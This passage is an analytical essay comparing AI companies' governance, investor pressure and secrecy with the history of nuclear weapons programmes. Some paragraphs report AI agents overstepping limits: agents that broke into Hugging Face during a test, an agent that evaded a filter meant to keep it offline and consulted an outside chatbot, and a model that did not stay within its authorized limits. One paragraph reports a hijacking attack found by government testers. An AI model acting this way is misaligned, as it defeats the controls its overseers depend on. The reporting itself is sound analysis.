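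A data center is also easier to finance because it has many possible uses. If a model fails, the owner can rent the data center to someone else, an option that did not exist for the reactors at Hanford.

### Who can overrule the investors

Investors in an ordinary company elect its directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. All the main American AI developers have weakened this power in some way, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they did so partly to protect a public purpose.

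Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and its directors must also weigh the interests of people its conduct materially affects. The duty is difficult to enforce because Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, allows only shareholders with a large enough stake, and not members of the public, to sue over how the directors strike the balance.

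Anthropic's second safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. A special share lets them elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold another special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including electing the remaining directors. Neither share pays dividends or gives its holder any claim on the company's value.

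Members of the public who buy Anthropic's stock cannot outvote the founders while the founders' special share exists. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that ordinary shareholders must trust the founders to do right by humanity. The large corporate partners, including Amazon and Google, hold mainly non-voting stock. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears.

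In thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together, and it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The arrangement protects Anthropic's leaders from Wall Street much more than it protects against the leaders' own mistakes.

OpenAI gives similar powers to a nonprofit. Under a reorganization it announced in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints the for-profit company's directors and can replace them at any time, although it owned only about a quarter of the stock, slightly less than Microsoft. The attorney general of Delaware, who had to review the plan, obtained a promise that on safety and security the directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On paper, this goes further than the law, which requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the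 two.

Legal control of an AI company may not be enough to govern it, as an earlier episode at OpenAI shows. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that had full legal control of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had no vote on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and most of the staff threatened to join him there. The board took Altman back within five days, and most of its members left.

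A single founder controls each of Meta and xAI. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, though he owns a much smaller part of the company. He could slow down or speed up Meta's AI work without asking shareholders, and Meta has no trust or foundation that could stop him. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, and he controls it through a special class of stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares these arrangements with Anthropic's. Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one to the public.

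Even investors without votes have some power. They can sell their stock or refuse to join the next funding round, and those that supply chips and computing power can favor their own AI products when allocating them. A company that must raise tens of billions of dollars a year has to consider how these investors might react, even if its charter allows it to disregard their wishes.

### Safety under investor pressure

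*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of its prospectus to risks and warned prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that the company also warned that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. Another listed risk is that competitive pressure could draw the company away from its mission.

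Lawyers write these risk disclosures partly to prevent lawsuits, since shareholders can sue over a risk that a company failed to mention, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect. Still, because of these disclosures, nobody who bought the stock can claim to have thought Anthropic was an ordinary software company. David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI while admitting that capabilities could advance faster than safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

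The clearest case of a company relaxing its rules came nine months before the IPO, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been in its safety framework, which sets danger thresholds for its models, until a new version took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor and Transformer, two news publications, reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

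This is good evidence that a company can withdraw a promise it made to itself without a regulator's approval. It is weaker evidence about investors, because the new condition concerns rivals, and a company might fear being overtaken even if it had no shareholders. Anthropic also took a costly stand against the government that same month, when it refused to lift its limits on military use and President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given way.

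Six months later, both leading companies stopped some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI announced on August 18 that for two weeks it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic disclosed on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

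OpenAI stopped work again in September after an agent in a training run evaded a filter meant to keep it off the internet and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

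These decisions came in a month when OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from investors. They disprove the strongest form of the claim about investor pressure, that a company in need of money will never delay a product for safety. The shelved release is the most persuasive example, because OpenAI gave up sales by shelving it.

But the pauses followed security failures that had become public or soon would, and OpenAI could have faced lawsuits and new regulation if it had carried on as before. A model that exceeds its instructions is also harder to sell to customers such as banks. The companies therefore had partly commercial reasons to pause, so these cases are weak evidence of what a company would do about a risk its customers couldn't see. The August pauses that the companies described lasted weeks. Outsiders also learn of pauses mainly from company announcements, and have no record of the times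 managers considered pausing and decided against it.

Financial pressure on OpenAI has increased since then. GPT-6.2, its next model, had what the Wall Street Journal called a lackluster debut, and sales stopped growing. On December 3 the company's president, Greg Brockman, told employees in a memo that OpenAI would become a public company and would face more scrutiny of its business results. He wrote that most projects should aim to pay off within about six months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by NTV. Safety research often takes longer than that to pay off, if it ever does, though Brockman was discussing products and the memo, as reported, doesn't mention safety testing.

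On the day of the IPO, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise is hard to reconcile with thezvi's reading of the prospectus, in which Anthropic says that any slowdown has to involve the whole industry, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research.

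The promise may be tested soon. In its amended filing, Anthropic said it might "imminently" reach the point at which its safety framework counts AI as dramatically accelerating progress, Rijo reports. That would bring extra safety rules into force. If the company then delays a profitable model while its competitors release theirs, and its share price falls, that will be better evidence that it keeps the promise than anything from 2026.

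### Racing without investors

Governments raced to build nuclear weapons without any investors, which counts against the view of some critics that profit is to blame for the race to develop frontier AI. These critics argue that the companies would have no reason to hurry if investors were not demanding growth.

By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found evidence that Germany, the rival Roosevelt had feared, was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December because the reason for the work was gone, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945, ten weeks before the first test. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that its scientists never worked harder to speed up the project than after the surrender. One reason was the war with Japan. Another was that the government had spent nearly $2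 billion and its officials wanted something to show for it.

Later the United States raced to close a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had led analysts to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was already ahead, but Kennedy's administration still ordered 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

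American firms made money from those missiles and lobbied for them, but fear of a rival is enough to start a race. The Soviet Union had no shareholders or private arms firms, and it still built thousands of missiles.

Profit may still make a race faster or harder to stop. Each superpower had one nuclear program, while private capital pays for several competing AI companies in the United States alone, so every American laboratory has rivals at home as well as in China. Governments can also agree to stop without losing customers. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests for almost three years from late 1958. An AI company that stopped for three years would still owe tens of billions of dollars for computing power, and competitors that agreed among themselves to slow down could face an antitrust suit. Removing the investors would ease these problems but would not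 remove the fear of rivals.

### Chinese developers

China's leading AI developers are also mostly private companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent pay for theirs with income from shopping, video and games. Two younger firms, Zhipu and MiniMax, sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, ten months before Anthropic's IPO. China has not put frontier AI under a government ministry, as it did with its nuclear weapons program.

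The Chinese state nonetheless has more ways to influence these companies than the US government has to influence American ones. One is ownership. City governments have invested in Zhipu, and in 2021 a state-backed entity took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary along with a seat on its board. The stake has little financial value, but the board seat gives officials an inside view of the company's decisions.

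Regulation matters more. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, who also set rules for political content. In July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable custom humanlike agents as new rules on such services were about to take effect, the South China Morning Post reported. The government also intervenes in the supply of chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's processors. The regulator apparently wanted to encourage them to use Chinese processors, although a purely commercial developer would have bought the better Nvidia chip.

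Outsiders cannot easily tell how far this influence extends to frontier research, because Chinese officials often give companies guidance in private. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, which suggests that the government has not treated the models as state secrets.

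## Who holds the secret knowledge

The US government decides who may learn how nuclear weapons work, and its control extends to private researchers, including some who never worked for it. AI companies control access to knowledge of how their own models work, and government officials who want to know more usually have to ask them.

### Secrecy before the law

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any official told them to. From February 1939, Leo Szilard and other scientists who had fled Europe urged colleagues to withhold fission papers so that Germany could not use them. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* recounts that when they discussed the idea with a government committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested they impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, because the government would do nothing. That June, the physicist Gregory Breit set up a system for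 reviewing fission papers before publication. His committee sent sensitive papers to only a few researchers, and journals would eventually print them with the original date so that the authors could still prove they had been first.

One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists also measured graphite, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. This is good evidence that secrecy can hold back a rival, although the Germans could have corrected the mistake with a better measurement. According to Inference (2021), the University of California scientists who discovered plutonium also kept the details of their discovery out of print until after the war.

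Civilians also introduced the "need to know" rule, under which people learn only what their job requires. Vannevar Bush's research committee adopted it in 1940, partly to convince the armed forces that professors could keep secrets. Groves later enforced it across the Manhattan Project. Quist writes that the rule significantly delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost caused an accidental chain reaction at the Y-12 plant.

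### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. An early draft of the law would have left basic science unrestricted, but Congress could not find a workable way to separate science from technology. The 1954 Act added weapon design to the definition and otherwise left it nearly unchanged.

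Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, a doctrine known as "born secret". Unlike ordinary military secrets, which an official must decide to classify, it is classified by law, and officials only decide whether to release it.

The doctrine applies to private citizens as well as government employees. A physicist working alone may lawfully discover a fact about bomb design, but she may share it only with people the government has authorized to know it. Without a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information, she might even lose the right to keep her own notes. After 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission issued "Q" clearances, which covered everything, and "L" clearances, which covered only the least sensitive material. People with a clearance may still see only the information they need for work, and the government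 can withdraw the clearance, as it did with Robert Oppenheimer's in 1954.

The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets the penalties. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can be imprisoned for life, and until 1969 could be executed. Someone who passes it on with only reason to believe it will be used for either purpose can be imprisoned for ten years. Both penalties apply whether or not the person obtained the data lawfully.

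Restricted Data has no expiry date. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could release it only if publication would not harm national security. In 1954 Congress relaxed the test to allow release that posed no "undue risk" and told the Commission to keep looking for material it could release. Since 1955 companies have been able to apply for permits to see data with civilian uses, provided their staff have clearances.

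This system gave the state a near monopoly of expertise, because almost everyone who knew weapons in detail worked for the government or held a clearance from it. Outsiders could check an official claim only when some physical evidence escaped. After an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, Joseph Rotblat worked out from published analyses of the ash that the bomb produced much more fallout than officials had disclosed. In 1958 the Commission stated that no instrument more than a few hundred miles away had detected an underground test in Nevada. This supported opponents of a test ban, who argued that the Soviet Union could cheat by testing underground. The journalist I. F. Stone asked government seismologists, whose records were not secret, and learned that a station in Alaska more than 2,000 miles away had detected the test. The Commission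 corrected its statement. Stone could not have checked a claim about the safety of handling a warhead in a similar way.

### The Smyth Report

Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, the main history of American nuclear secrecy, begins with the Manhattan Project. A review by the Federation of American Scientists lists the basic questions that officials faced there, including what a nuclear secret was and when to disclose one, which they first answered publicly by releasing a book.

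Groves asked Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write an account of the project that the Army could publish once it had used the bomb. The Army released the Smyth Report on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The report gave citizens a basis for debate and showed the project's scientists how much they could say. In a foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

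Under written rules, Smyth and the Army's reviewers could include a fact that helped readers understand the project or was of real scientific interest, if competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it. They could also include a fact that had no real bearing on making bombs, or that a small team in a good college laboratory could discover within a year. These rules favored physics, much of which scientists had published before the war. The Smyth Report had little on the chemistry and metallurgy the plants relied on, and nothing on implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb of compressing plutonium with explosives. Many readers therefore came to see the bomb as the work of physicists rather than of industry.

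The report was also useful to the Soviet Union, which printed about 30,000 copies of a translation. The Army's first edition mentioned that fission products can poison a reactor and stop it. The editors removed this remark from the Princeton University Press edition, but the Soviet translators had both versions and kept the remark, which the editors had shown to be important by deleting it.

### United States v. Progressive

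For three decades, publishers and companies mostly complied when the Commission objected. In March 1950 it asked Scientific American to cut parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges at the Commission's request.

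In 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article by Howard Morland, a journalist without a clearance. The government sued to prevent publication. Quist describes this as the only time the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that would not comply.

Judge Robert Warren set out both sides' arguments in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The magazine argued that Morland had used public information, that other countries could get it too, and that the government was censoring the press based on conjecture. The government replied that some of the information had never been published and, more broadly, that facts that are harmless separately can become secret when combined. Bethe testified for the government that Morland's article described the essential design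 of a hydrogen bomb. Evidence for the magazine relied partly on the article that the Commission had censored in 1950.

Warren ruled for the government. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. Twenty-six years after the first American success, only five countries had the weapon, which suggested to him that the secret was harder to find than the magazine claimed. He also saw no reason why citizens needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. His main reason was what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct him if he wrongly blocked the article, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

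The government then had trouble keeping the secret. An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found technical reports on hydrogen bombs on open shelves at Los Alamos. Officials reclassified the reports and closed the library, according to EBSCO. Warren later refused to lift his order in a classified opinion that the defendants never got to read. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory listed public sources for the supposed secret in a letter to a senator. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

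Because the government dropped the case, no higher court ruled on whether the born secret doctrine is constitutional. Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* notes that the secret is now so familiar that it appears in children's textbooks. India first claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, and North Korea in 2016, so Morland's article does not seem to have led quickly to the spread that Warren feared. But nobody can know in advance how much a publication will help a foreign program, and Warren's reasoning would justify censorship whenever the possible harm is large enough.

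### KMS Fusion

By the 1960s, some companies hoped to make money from research closely related to nuclear weapons. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, another review of Wellerstein's book, mentions firms working on centrifuges and laser fusion. KMS Industries, a Michigan company, took up laser fusion, in which lasers are fired at a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse and release energy.

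The idea came from Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had consulted for Los Alamos in 1953 and knew how hydrogen bombs worked. In 1968 he began calculations on heating the fuel with a laser and found that the laser would also crush it, which made fusion look much easier. He took the idea to the Commission, whose director of classification advised him to apply for patents. A security official then told him that the work was secret and that he had to stop. *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008) records that the company appealed to Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, who let it go ahead. He gave permission in 1970, and the company had to keep its work as secret as the government's weapons laboratories kept theirs.

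Brueckner did not know that Livermore had been working on laser fusion in secret since about 1960. One government scientist accused him of stealing the idea. In 1972 Livermore researchers published results on compressing fuel with lasers, including points Brueckner had not been free to make in his own papers. KMS was in an awkward position because it competed with the laboratories while the Commission decided what each side could publish.

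Secrecy also hid a mistake from the company. Brueckner thought a laser with about one kilojoule of energy could ignite the fuel, but his estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand. The Commission had asked Livermore to check his figures with a secret computer program, which predicted about a thousandth of the output he expected. KMS did not know the result. In May 1974 the company produced fusion neutrons, the first published success of its kind, but the yield was close to Livermore's forecast. The company's founder, Kip Siegel, died in 1975 while asking Congress for money. He had sold parts of his business to pay for a project that government scientists had good reason to think would fall short.

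Brueckner already knew the design of the hydrogen bomb, so he was not an outsider who had independently stumbled on a secret. He told Wellerstein in 2008 that the Commission had been strict but reasonable and had delayed him by only a few months. Wellerstein noted that letters from the time gave a different impression. SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers, is a clearer case of born secrecy. The Energy Secretary ruled in 2001 that parts of it were Restricted Data. Secrecy News at first called that ruling unique, then corrected itself after officials recalled the KMS case and at least one other.

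The restrictions continued long after the company's hopes had faded. The government granted one of Brueckner's patents 11 years after he applied for it. Officials decided only in December 1993 to release important parts of Livermore's laser fusion work, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994). Even after that, Wellerstein had to reconstruct the history from declassified papers and freedom-of-information requests, Scienceline (2015) reported.

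### What AI companies keep to themselves

AI companies rely mainly on trade secret law. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The law punishes theft but, unlike the born secret doctrine, lets anyone who discovers the same information independently use or publish it.

Employees also sign confidentiality agreements, some of which have covered more than technical secrets. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company and threatened to take back their equity if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In California, where most of the companies are based, employers generally cannot stop staff from joining a competitor. Researchers who move may not take documents or disclose confidential details, but they can use their experience at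 the new company.

The companies publish less than they once did. In 2020, OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-3 model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and described its training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some important papers by six months. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

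Outsiders can test a released AI model by paying for access, which they could never do with a warhead. Independent researchers regularly find ways around a model's safeguards and publish them. But they cannot test an unreleased model. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the public learned from a newspaper about the model's failures in internal tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that some of the worst dangers could arise before release, during training or while a company uses a model internally.

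| | Restricted Data | AI company secrets |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Nuclear weapons, fissionable material and its use for energy | Whatever the company chooses to protect |
| What it compels | Silence toward anyone without authorization | Silence toward anyone outside the company, as contracts and trade secret law require |
| Whom it binds | Everyone, including independent discoverers | Staff, partners and thieves, but not independent discoverers |
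| How long it lasts | Until the government releases it | Until the company publishes it or others find it out |
| Who may lift it | The government | The company |
| Highest prison term | Life | 15 years, for theft that benefits a foreign government |

Control over disclosure is the most important difference for policy. The government can order a company to keep nuclear information secret, but no general federal law requires an AI company to tell officials everything it knows about a model. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the largest models to report their plans and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that even while the order was in force, companies did not have to run any particular test. California and New York have since passed laws that require some disclosure.

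### How officials get to see the models

The government's own scientists cannot easily fill the gap in its knowledge of frontier AI. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written by two Los Alamos staff members and a guest scientist, argued that the national laboratories did too little work on AI to avoid being surprised by it. For most of the previous 80 years, by contrast, the United States had often made disruptive discoveries first. The paper also found that the government had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defense needs, mainly because it lacked computing power and bought technology too slowly.

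Officials therefore depend on agreements with the companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. The companies entered these agreements voluntarily, and neither institute has a general legal right to demand access to a model.

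Voluntary testing has produced useful results. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American center had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take control of computer systems the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI also gave the British testers private information about its safeguards against biological misuse, and they reported more than a dozen weaknesses. But the public learned of these results from OpenAI itself, which also fixed the flaws. An embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff, would depend less on what the company chose to show.

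A company cannot lawfully obtain much of the knowledge it would need to judge whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. If the model gives detailed instructions for a weapon, the company's engineers do not know whether the instructions would work, and the people who do know are not allowed to tell them. If the instructions were correct, the company might also have produced Restricted Data that its staff had no clearance to read.

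Anthropic took this problem to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Energy agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. In April 2024, the agency's experts began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by trying to get dangerous information out of it. The company believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

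After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish conversations about building weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list so that staff without clearances could use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically, and ran it on part of Claude's traffic. Because the agency could not share its secrets and the company did not want to share users' conversations, they tested the classifier on invented conversations, which the company wrote from the agency's examples. The agency checked the results.

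The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons questions, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of the test conversations correctly, which implies that about three-quarters of them were dangerous. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 invented prompts, which would leave only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have a more than 40% chance of raising no false alarms in a test of that size. Real traffic contains far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones, so even a low error rate could produce many false alarms. Anthropic found that the classifier flagged discussions of news from the Middle East, though a second program that examined flagged conversations in groups identified them as harmless.

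In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist and the institute's chief AI scientist, calls the project security theater. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. A possible reply is the government's argument against *The Progressive*, that someone can assemble a secret from public facts. A capable model might do this faster than Morland did. The agency's tests presumably provide some evidence of whether Claude can. But the agency has not published the detailed results, so outsiders have to take its word and the company's, much as they did with official claims about the bomb.

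Companies can also employ people with security clearances, who can attend secret briefings and see the results of such tests. This helps a company's leaders learn that something is wrong, but it helps engineers less, because cleared employees are not allowed to explain the details to colleagues without clearances. The government also decides who gets a clearance, so relying on cleared staff gives officials some influence over who can do the job.

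### Spies and thieves

The secrecy at Los Alamos did not stop Soviet spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived in 1944 with the British team. British officials had vouched for him, and the Americans accepted their word. He worked on implosion and gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before the first test. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, separately passed on implosion secrets, and a machinist named David Greenglass supplied sketches. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the design of the Nagasaki bomb. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had read old Soviet messages.

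Fuchs knew so much partly because the scientists at Los Alamos talked to each other. Oppenheimer had persuaded Groves to allow a weekly meeting where senior staff could discuss the whole project. Stricter compartmentalization might have limited what Fuchs learned, but it would also have made the implosion problem harder to solve. Someone also had to understand the whole design, and compartmentalization could not have protected it from a spy in that job.

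Historians commonly estimate that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two. It did not save more time because, even with a design, the Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium. Wellerstein, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that American policymakers left the war wrongly believing that a single atomic "secret" would keep other countries from building a bomb.

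Stolen model weights are more like a stolen bomb than a stolen bomb design. A thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the owner needed to train it. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers for research use only, and within about a week someone posted them on an internet forum. This was closer to a leak than a theft, but Meta could not get the weights back.

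Most of the publicly known thefts involve methods rather than model weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. The New York Times reported the breach more than a year later. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers while building ties with Chinese technology companies.

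Competitors can also learn from a model without breaking in, by collecting its answers and training their own model on them, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The figures are Anthropic's own and do not measure how much the three developers gained.

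### Whether to classify AI research

Some writers want the government to protect AI research as it protects nuclear secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the companies' security was so weak that they were effectively giving their discoveries to China. Security costs money and slows researchers down, so a company in a race may spend too little on it. A RAND study cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from the most capable foreign governments without their own government's help.

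Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, points out that the Department of Energy and its predecessors have protected nuclear secrets for almost 80 years. Poneman, who was deputy energy secretary from 2009 to 2014, thinks the department's laboratories could also help rival AI companies while keeping their secrets apart. Idaho National Laboratory already does this for companies developing nuclear reactors, by assigning separate teams and limiting what they share. A similar arrangement would give AI companies some of the benefits of official security without making all their research secret. Poneman thinks it is too late for governments to monopolize AI, because the people, money and intellectual property are mostly in private hands.

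The history of the bomb and current practice in AI both support the objection about scrutiny. Independent researchers find flaws in AI models because they can use the models and publish their results. If the methods and test results were classified, only people with clearances could check a company's safety claims, and the government could withdraw their clearances. Companies might also fail to learn from each other. KMS spent its investors' money without knowing about Livermore's contrary calculation, and an AI company could likewise keep training a model without knowing that a classified project had found a danger in the same method.

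Classification would also shrink the workforce. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Many of those educated in China would find it hard to get a security clearance, and some would probably go to work elsewhere. The Manhattan Project also relied on foreign scientists, but it was recruiting during a war, from people who had fled the enemy.

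The security argument is strongest for weights. A company can lock up a file without preventing anyone from discussing the science, and outsiders can test a model without having its weights. The argument is much weaker for research ideas, because Chinese developers already build capable models and publish some of their own methods. Classification would not prevent distillation, since customers would still receive the model's answers. It might protect an important new method for a time, but an authorized insider could still leak it, as Fuchs did with nuclear secrets that he almost always had permission to see.

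A government that took over AI research could keep some internal scrutiny. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving technical staff a formal way to object to safety decisions, with someone else presenting the objection so that the objector could stay anonymous. A board of experts could approve or block major steps. These measures would help, but outsiders still could not tell whether the board was doing its job.

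Breit's wartime committee offers a more limited model, in which researchers submit only their most dangerous findings for review and publish the rest. The Federation of American Scientists made a similar suggestion in the *Progressive* case, urging the two sides to reach an agreement out of court. It warned the court that other technologies, such as genetic engineering, could raise the same conflict. Breit could get physicists to cooperate because most wanted credit, which they still received when a paper was printed later with its original date. An AI company also wants to use a new method before its competitors do, so it would have less reason to show the method to a committee that might share it.

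## What strategists can advise, and whom

Defense intellectuals learned nuclear secrets by working for the government. An agency would ask them a question, give them clearances and data, and listen to their briefings. It could then order a change in its own forces. AI strategists are freer to write what they like, but none of their readers has authority over every frontier model.

### Where to keep the bombers

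In the summer of 1951, Air Force headquarters staff asked RAND how well the Air Force's nuclear bombers would survive an atomic attack. Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained as a mathematical logician, led the work. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), RAND's report R-266, started from the Air Force's earlier plan for 1956. The force would have about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers, counting the reconnaissance version, with a combat radius of 1,750 nautical miles. Its peacetime bases in the United States were at least 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland, so nearly all the combat-ready medium bombers would move to about 70 overseas bases once war began.

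The team judged each possible base by four distances: to the targets, to the best points for entering Soviet air defenses, to the base's own supplies, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack it. A base close to the Soviet Union allowed the Air Force to use smaller, cheaper bombers, but it was easy to attack. A distant base was safer, but the cost of a bomber that could reach its target without refueling rose faster and faster with distance, and larger aircraft were easier to intercept. The team combined these effects to compare how much destruction each system could inflict if the Soviet Union attacked the bases during the war.

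| Base system | Finding |
|---|---|
| Bombers operate from forward bases overseas | Too vulnerable on the ground |
| Bombers operate from overseas bases farther back | Still more vulnerable than any system based in the United States |
| Bombers fly from the United States and refuel in the air | Safer, but so expensive that total striking power would fall drastically |
| Bombers fly from the United States and land overseas briefly to refuel | The greatest destructive power of the four |

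The team expected the earlier plan to leave most of the force seriously damaged before it could take off. Brief refueling stops were much safer because the bombers would spend little of their time on exposed bases. The bombers at home would also need protection, mainly enough radar warning to take off before an attack arrived.

In 1952, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, had RAND speed up the study, R-266. RAND finished it the following year and presented it throughout the headquarters staff and at several Air Force commands, according to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956). By September 1953, an Air Force committee had written a top secret report on the staff's analysis of the study. RAND did not release the full version of R-266 until April 1954, so officers heard the argument in briefings well before they could read all of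 it.

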